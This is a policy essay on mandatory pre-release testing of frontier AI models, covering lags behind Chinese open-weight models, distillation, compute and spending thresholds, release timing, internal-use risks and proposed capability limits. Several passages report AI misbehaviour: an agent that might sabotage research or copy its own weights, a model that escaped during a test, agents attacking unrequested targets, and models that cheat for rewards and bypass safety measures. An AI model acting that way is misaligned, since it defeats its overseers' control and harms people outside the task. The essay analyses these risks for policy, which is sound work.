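The argument for a common test also depends on the rule covering every serious rival. Suppose a third developer competes with the two in the earlier example, but the rule doesn't apply to it because it is based abroad or its models fall below a threshold. The rule still stops the two covered developers from gaining an advantage over each other by skipping tests, but both release later than they would without it. In the meantime, some of their customers buy from the third developer.

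If the outsider takes 3 from each covered developer in this way, a careful developer earns 43 instead of 46, still more than the 42 each would earn without the rule if both skipped the work. If the outsider takes 5, they earn 41 each and would rather have no rule.

The outsider also makes the rule harder to enforce. A covered developer that skips the work undetected keeps the customers it would have lost to the outsider. If that loss would have been 3, the developer gains 9 from skipping instead of 6. If the test catches half of omissions, the penalty then has to exceed 9 to deter skipping.

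How much business developers under the rule lose to an outsider depends on how far behind the outsider is, what it charges and whether customers can buy from it. A bank whose security rules forbid Chinese software can't switch to a Chinese model at any price, but other customers can save a lot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index, at 60 percent of the price. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Outsiders probably win mostly routine work, and they would win much of it even without any testing.

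### How far behind the outsiders are

The main developers outside an American rule are Chinese companies, many of which publish their models' weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights a month before, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but an American rule could cover Amazon.

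Other measures give longer lags. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. For cyberattacks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and puts the lag at six to seven months. The joint British and American assessment in July also found Kimi K3 behind the leading closed models on cyberattacks.

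*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers of open models have trained on material resembling the public tests, in which case the public scores understate the lag. All these figures compare released models, and companies in either country may be using stronger ones internally.

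China's shortage of computing power is larger than its lag in models. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images of its cooling equipment and from chip sales. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). The largest American site, Colossus 2, has about 14 times as much capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

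Comparing single sites overstates the gap, because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity.

Even Horinger could train a strong model. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site would take about five weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills. Colossus 2 would take less than three days. The shortage therefore limits how many large experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve more than it limits their ability to train one such model.

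### Open-weight releases

When the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone because it ran on computers the company controlled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public. A regulator can order the developer to take down the download page, but everyone who already has a copy can keep using it and pass it on.

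This makes the timing of a test much more important. A suspension after release, like the one the FRONTIER Act allows, can stop further sales of a closed model but does little about an open one, for which only a decision before publication would work.

A model with published weights would also need a different test. Anyone can train away its refusals or run it without the monitoring software a company would use, so the safeguards tested may be gone within a week. The tester should instead measure what the model can do with its safeguards off. Removing dangerous material from the training data is the safety measure most likely to survive publication, though further training can sometimes undo that too.

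Lawmakers could ban the publication of models above some level of danger. Mozilla reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models. An American ban also would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights.

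Testing closed models therefore protects people only for a limited time. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on cyberattacks, and an ability first appears in a closed model in April, anyone will be able to download a model with that ability by about November. Hospitals and software companies can use those months to repair weaknesses, but safeguards on the closed model won't protect them afterwards.

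### Distillation

A developer can also catch up by copying a tested model. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The copy is rarely as good as the original, but its developer avoids much of the cost of learning how to produce such answers.

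A copy trained on another model's answers may not inherit the original developer's safety work. It doesn't acquire the monitoring software and filters that run alongside the original, because they are not part of the answers, and the copier can delete refusals from the data before training. Safeguards do limit what can be copied directly, because a model that refuses questions about nerve agents provides no answers to those questions for the copy to learn from. But a copier can collect millions of harmless programming answers, and the skill they teach is also useful for breaking into computers.

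In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one of several factors. Either view is plausible given the gap in computing power.

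Under Anthropic's proposed framework, covered developers would monitor for unauthorised distillation and have new channels for reporting it to the government and to each other. Distillation is difficult to detect when a copier spreads its questions over thousands of accounts that each look like an ordinary customer's. A testing rule would incidentally help a little, because outsiders cannot start copying a model through its public interface until it is released.

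### What a compute threshold misses

Most rules decide which models to cover by the number of operations used in training. A regulator can estimate this figure before the model exists, and for years it was a fair guide to what the model could do. A common estimate for the main training run is six operations per parameter per token of text. A model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time and trains on 80 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹³), or about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is just below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53 (as summarised by the National Law Review) and well above the 10²⁵ threshold Anthropic has proposed.

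On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that make the higher threshold look badly out of date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of how well its models predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), it also states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods.

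SB 53's wording does not fix the problem with its threshold. The law counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Including later training matters because it can add a great deal of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. However, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the company's figure already includes later training.

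Anthropic is probably still a covered developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations. But SB 53 requires a published risk summary only for new models above the threshold, so Anthropic could legally have released most of its 2026 models without one. A rival whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

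Nesov also guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since then need only a third as many. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶, and one more small improvement would take it below the threshold. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the same model would fall below Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

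Legislators can lower the threshold, but not quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Lawmakers replaced this power with a yearly report to the legislature from the California Department of Technology, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The European Union is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it.

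### Thresholds based on ability or spending

A rule could set its threshold by what models can do, a change Anthropic suggests making as dangerous models become cheaper to train. This would cover an efficient model or a distilled copy that a compute threshold misses. But someone would have to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. A regulator could solve this with a short screening test for a wide group of developers and a full test for models that score well, but developers would have to submit honestly to the screening, and the pass mark would need frequent revision.

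Spending is easier to check, because companies keep accounts. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A threshold this low would catch many developers that pose little danger, while Anthropic's proposed threshold of $1 billion could miss a company that copies its rivals cheaply. Revenue is a worse guide for open-weight developers, which may earn little from a model they give away. An American regulator would also struggle to inspect the accounts of a company in China.

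The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. A regulator would still have to prove where the copy's training data came from.

Combining the measures would leave fewer gaps than using any one alone. The rule would cover any developer that exceeded either a spending threshold or a capability threshold. Training compute would serve as an early sign that a developer was about to exceed one of them.

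### Bringing outsiders under the rule

A country can apply its rule to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. The EU AI Act works this way, so a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. If a developer refuses to comply, the government can fine its local business or stop cloud companies and app stores from selling the model. This removes the outsider's advantage in that market, but developers outside the rule may still have an advantage in other countries. The rule is also hard to enforce against downloadable models, because a company with no staff or assets in the country can ignore a fine.

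Governments could also refuse to buy untested models, and might extend the ban to their contractors. They can do this through purchasing rules, without a licensing law. The effect depends on how much a developer sells to them. If government contracts provide 5 percent of the revenue in the earlier example, losing them costs 2.5, which is less than the 6 a developer gains by skipping the work undetected. A Chinese company that doesn't sell to the American government would lose no revenue.

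Export controls on chips can keep a foreign developer further behind, though they don't make it test its models. Rented chips, smuggling and distillation have weakened the controls. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that in November Washington and the American developers moved to block all three at once, and suggests that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six. This is one commentator's forecast, and better training methods could offset some of the effect by reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

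Mutual recognition of test results among allied countries would shorten the delay from testing. A model that passed in Britain would not need another test in the United States or Japan. If each country's test took 30 days and the three countries tested in turn, a developer would wait 90 days without an agreement and 30 with one. Aviation authorities already rely on much of each other's work when they certify aircraft.

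Countries would first have to agree on what counts as a pass, or developers would all go to the most lenient institute, much as they might choose a lenient private evaluator. Countries would also have to trust each other with unreleased models. That trust can be fragile, as the United States showed in September when it reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers. An agreement among allies would not cover Chinese developers unless China joined.

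### Whether testing at home gives China the lead

Opponents of mandatory testing argue that a country that delays its own developers will lose the lead to one that doesn't. David Sacks reportedly raised a similar worry with President Trump in May. Supporters reply that a delay of a few weeks matters little when Chinese models are months behind.

The table gives a rough comparison based on the measured lags, assuming that a test delays only the American developer's release and that its rival stays on schedule.

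| Measure of the lead | Lead without a test | After a 14-day delay | After a 30-day delay | After a 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days | 50 days | 34 days | None; 26 days behind |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 79 days | 63 days | 3 days |
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's general index | About 120 days | 106 days | 90 days | 30 days |
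| Open-weight models on cyberattacks | About 195 days | 181 days | 165 days | 105 days |

A 14-day delay would leave most of the lead intact on every measure. The objection is harder to dismiss at 30 days, because that delay would remove nearly half of the shortest lead, though only about 15 percent of the lead in cyberattack abilities. At 90 days, the objection is strong for general abilities. Six months of testing, which GPT-4 reportedly received, would erase the lead on all but the longest estimates for cyberattack abilities.

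The lead shrinks only once, not with every new model. If an American company releases each model 30 days later than it otherwise would, its lead falls from 93 days to 63 and stays there, unless the delay also slows the training of later models.

The table probably overstates the loss. A rival that relies on distillation can't copy an American model until it is released, so the test delays the rival too. Chinese companies also go through their own government's assessment before a public launch, which can take months. While an American model is being tested, the American government and perhaps some trusted companies already have it, so the country still has the technology during the 30 days that customers wait.

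A country can also lose its lead if its developers skip safety work. In its framework, Anthropic treats model weights as a target for foreign governments and asks developers to protect them against theft. If a developer neglects security to release a model a month earlier and a rival steals the weights, the theft eliminates the rival's 93-day lag.

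## Whether capability development continues at the same pace

The comparison with Chinese developers was based on the assumption that a test delays the release of an American model but not the training of later ones. Whether that is true depends mostly on money and on how the developer uses its models internally.

### Training and release on separate schedules

Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and trains the next one while an evaluator tests the one it just finished. Without a test, it would release models in months 4, 8 and 12. A one-month test delays these releases to months 5, 9 and 13, but they are still four months apart, and training continues as before.

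A slow evaluator also increases the time between releases. If a new model is ready every four months, but a single evaluator needs five months per model and can test only one at a time, the second model waits a month for its turn, the third two months and the fourth three.

| Model | Training ends | Release after a one-month test | Release after a five-month test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 9 |
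| Second | Month 8 | Month 9 | Month 14 |
| Third | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 19 |
| Fourth | Month 16 | Month 17 | Month 24 |

Releases now come every five months while training still takes four, so the backlog keeps growing. The tenth model would reach customers 14 months after the developer finished it. A sensible developer would skip a model now and then, and submit its newest one whenever the evaluator was free. It would still release a model every five months, but none would be more than eight months old at release. The public would see fewer releases with bigger improvements, and the same overall rate of progress over several years.

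The test also widens the gap between the best model inside the company and the best one on sale. With a one-month test, the developer has a stronger model in-house for one month in every four, and with a five-month test it has one all the time.

### How a release rule could slow training

Developers pay for training partly with revenue from earlier models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a flywheel in which more revenue funds more computing power. By Todd's figures, frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in 2026.

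Revenue that grows eightfold in a year doubles every four months. Suppose a developer had no outside money and could start each training run only after the previous model had doubled its revenue. A one-month test would then slow development permanently, because every cycle would take five months instead of four and revenue would grow 5.3-fold a year instead of eightfold.

Real developers depend much less on last month's sales, because they borrow and sell shares on the strength of future revenue. A release rule would slow them mainly by making investors doubt that revenue. One small piece of evidence suggests that investors can tolerate a short delay. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about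 8 percent in early trading. But this was only one morning's trading, after a week in which the shares had dipped below their offer price, and investors might worry far more about a government that could block a model indefinitely.

Developers also learn from customers, who find faults that testers miss. In the example, a developer with no test has had customers using its first model for four months when it starts training the third. With a one-month test, customers have used the first model for three months, and with a five-month test they have not used it at all, because the evaluator is still testing it. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to improve. Customers' conversations help make an assistant more reliable. They matter less for mathematics and programming, because a model can practise on problems with checkable answers and the developer's own staff can report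 its faults.

A strict test would make developers do more safety work, which takes people and chips away from building better models. The tests themselves may use little computing power. OpenAI's automated attacks on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 used about 0.3 percent as much as a training run of 10²⁶ operations, assuming an A100 does a third as much useful work as an H100. Monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's uses far more, and a rule that required it would slow training if chips were scarce.

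Outsiders can rarely see how a developer divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this, along with how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee AI agents. If several developers published these figures regularly, it would help a regulator find out whether a testing rule had moved computing power into safety work.

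Finally, a developer that expects officials to block a model has less reason to train it. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the model would earn $3 billion if released. The run is worth the money unless the chance of a permanent block is above two thirds. But the developer may still be able to use a blocked model for its own research. If that use is worth $500 million, the developer would go ahead unless the chance of a block were above 83 percent. If it is worth more than $1 billion, the developer would go ahead even if it knew the model would be blocked.

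### Models that stay inside the company

Some people at the leading developers already expect to build models they will not release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale and had struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

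The sources are anonymous, and people who fear a technology may overstate its power. However, there is public evidence that the unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

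A company that kept its best model to itself could still earn money from it. According to Mills, one idea is to sell products for business, science and mathematics instead of giving customers the model. A testing rule might not cover such products. For example, a company that used a model to design a drug and sold only the design might not count as having released the model. It would then get much of the revenue without the test.

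A delay in release can also free resources for training. Engineers who would have been launching a model can work on the next one, and the company can train it on chips it had reserved for the delayed model's customers.

If all developers share one slow evaluator, finishing first becomes more valuable. Suppose two developers finish their models a week apart and the evaluator needs five months for each. The faster developer would have a one-week lead without mandatory testing but a five-month lead with it, because the slower developer's test can't start until the first test ends. Both would have a strong reason to train faster. The regulator could avoid this by testing the two models at the same time, or by drawing lots among models that arrive in the same month.

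### AI models that help build the next ones

A developer loses less by keeping a model in-house if the model can help build its successor. Researchers call the strongest form of this "recursive self-improvement", where AI systems build better AI systems that build still better ones.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on internal data that outsiders do not normally see. The team examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

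*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. If that is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

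The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI to speed up than the rest of research. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted also had "multiple plausible interpretations", but it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

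A release rule would do little to slow this kind of acceleration, because a developer's researchers can use a model before customers do. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's two models did not prevent the faster progress that METR found that autumn. But the withdrawal lasted only three weeks, so it is a weak test, and Anthropic might have moved even faster without it.

### The risks of an unreleased model

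Testing only before release also leaves the public exposed to unreleased models. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that such testing suits cars, toys and medical devices, because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can harm others while still inside the company. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which have to be secured long before they are used.

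One danger is that someone could steal a model's weights and use the model without the developer's safeguards. This risk lasts as long as the weights exist, even if the developer keeps the model off the market or stops using it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the unintended release of Meta's LLaMA model as an example of how weights can spread. LLaMA was far weaker than today's models, so the leak did much less damage than a similar one might do now.

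Employees could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. METR doubted that the public would want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. A test held after months of internal use does nothing to prevent this.

The model may also cause harm by itself. METR warned that an AI agent inside a company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and that this could happen even during training. The Hugging Face break-in about 18 months later did not involve sabotage or stolen weights, but it supports METR's argument because a test scheduled for just before release would have come too late.

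A testing rule could add to these risks by lengthening the time in which only insiders know what a model can do, because outsiders cannot prepare for an ability they don't know about. But METR notes that secrecy offers some protection, since thieves may not know there is anything worth stealing.

METR still considered testing before release necessary. It wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before a model came into wide internal use, and to forecast future models' abilities so they could avoid building any they could not control. It also recommended better security, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure and stronger whistleblower protection.

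### Rules that apply before release

A test before internal use can slow development in a way that a test before release does not, because the people building the next model can't use the newest one until the test is finished. The draft SAFE AI Act would require such a test. The export order of June 2026 also restricted internal use, because it applied to Anthropic's non-citizen employees.

Anthropic has adopted a voluntary rule of this kind. It now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve the next one, and Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. Suppose a developer takes four months to build a model with its newest model's help, and would work at half that speed without it. A 14-day wait would make each cycle a week longer, because the developer would do only seven days' worth of work in that time. A 60-day wait would add a month and a 90-day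 wait a month and a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could still use older models.

Such a rule would be hard to enforce. After METR's findings, Lorica asked what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. If an engineer uses a new model to fix a software tool, and other engineers later use that tool in a training run, the model has arguably helped build its successor. A developer could also use an unfinished version of the model before the waiting period starts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats embedded evaluators as the main way to verify commitments like this one, and wants them to examine the training process as well as finished models.

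Another option is to test a model at set points during training. If a 16-week run stopped for three days at each of four points, it would take about 11 percent longer. A developer could avoid most of that delay by saving a copy for the evaluator and continuing the run, but the model might then become dangerous before the results arrived. Further training, or adding tools to a finished model, can also bring out dangerous abilities that earlier tests did not find, as CFG points out.

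CFG would go further and have governments define which systems are too risky to build. Developers would have to guarantee that a system was safe before they began developing it. A forbidden model could not be stolen, since it would not exist, but this approach requires a good forecast of what a training run will produce.

The proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic rely on periodic assessments instead. Besides the CAISI evaluation before release, OpenAI wants developers above certain capability thresholds to undergo regular assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The assessors would look first at progress toward recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, security and monitoring. OpenAI argues that evaluations triggered by a release may not let governments see enough of how capabilities develop. CAISI would receive the findings and advise policymakers, who could decide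 on further safeguards.

OpenAI also wants to protect frequent releases. Its blueprint would set thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation, so that small updates could go out without one.

The risk reports in Anthropic's framework, due every six months, would cover all the models a developer sells and any "substantially riskier models" it uses internally. They might have to appear more often if progress accelerated. A developer that finishes a model every four months could use a new one for almost six months before a report covered it, and would have finished its successor by then. An embedded evaluator could notice the problem sooner.

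The two proposals also treat incidents differently. OpenAI would require reports about "deployed models", but it is not clear whether this covers a model that escapes during a test, as OpenAI's own did. Anthropic's definition explicitly includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

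Neither proposal would stop a training run because of an assessor's findings. A government would mainly use periodic assessments to learn when development was becoming dangerous, and would then decide what to do.

### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that could slow AI development across the industry. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would also apply to models that a company never releases.

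OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the probabilities it gives to the N tokens that actually come next are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.08. A better model that gives each a probability of 1/6 has a perplexity of 6 and a loss of about 1.79. An agreed limit might bar any developer from training a model with a perplexity below 6 until it could show that people could still monitor such a model.

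Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure the week before and published the company's scores. In his version, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. This could give developers a new reason to do safety work. If two developers reached the limit in March but one met the milestone in May and the other in August, the first would have a three-month head start on the next generation of models.

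This would work only if someone could tell whether a developer had met the milestone, which is hard when models recognise tests and write down less of their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a penalty, a developer close to the limit could gain by crossing it while its rivals waited.

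Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December in reply to Pachocki and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers the loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have also liked rules tied to this stage because a government could track the chips and energy that larger runs needed.

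Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable. It leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which is used to train models to solve scientific problems and write software. A limit on loss would have treated Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet the same, although their abilities differed.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. For example, a developer could leave some kinds of text out of pretraining so that the model predicted them badly, and teach the missing skills later.

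Even an honest developer that reached the limit on loss could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan expects such a limit to push developers toward that method. The shift might make models more dangerous. Mills reports that reinforcement learning is one of the methods that worry researchers most, because models learn to cheat for rewards and may bypass safety measures if that raises their score.

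These are strong objections to using the loss alone. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for other measurements, and developers could add a test of finished models or count the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. Each addition would close a gap but give the developers more to negotiate and verify.

### Whether slower development is desirable

People who want safe products and fast progress can count it as an advantage that a release test does not slow development. A one-month test delays every new model by a month. A rule that stretched each development cycle from four months to five would delay later models much more, because a model that would have arrived after four years would take five. If such models helped cure diseases, some patients would die waiting for them. Amodei acknowledges this harm and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years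 later.

A slowdown also shortens a country's lead over rivals that do not slow down. Unlike a delay in release, it shortens the lead further with each model. Suppose an American developer is four months ahead of a rival and both need four months per model. If a 90-day wait before internal use lengthened the American cycle to five and a half months, the rival would finish its third model before the American developer did.

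Another argument against slowing down is that safety researchers might not have used the extra time well. Amodei thought so in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI was speeding up its own development, and in the Hugging Face incident a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

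For people who share this view, what safety researchers need most is time, and a rule that requires testing before release but leaves development at full speed does not give them more of it. Suppose a study of how a model deceives its users takes a year. If the developer finishes a model every four months, the study's results will be about a model three generations old. If the developer doubles its pace, that model will be six generations old.

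AI might also speed up safety research, and if it helped as much there as in capabilities research, the gap between the two would not widen. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because METR's evidence of acceleration came mostly from tasks with clear answers, and many questions about whether a model is safe don't have one. A developer could still narrow the gap by moving people and chips into safety research, even without a rule that slowed capability development.

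Supporters of slowing down disagree about how far to go. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants a law that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

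*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with parts of this plan but calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". On this view, good practices that spread from Anthropic to its competitors do not make up for the company's part in the race to superintelligence.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown, and a general slowdown can protect the leader. This is a good reason not to let companies write the limits, although it does not settle whether limits are needed. In its June blueprint, OpenAI also says no single company should decide the pace of AI development, and leaves the choice to democratic governments.

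The risk of losing the lead remains the hardest problem for a government that wants to slow development. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. If the controls also slowed Chinese developers, an American law could require a longer wait before internal use without giving up the lead. Otherwise, keeping the law would give up more of the lead with each new model.
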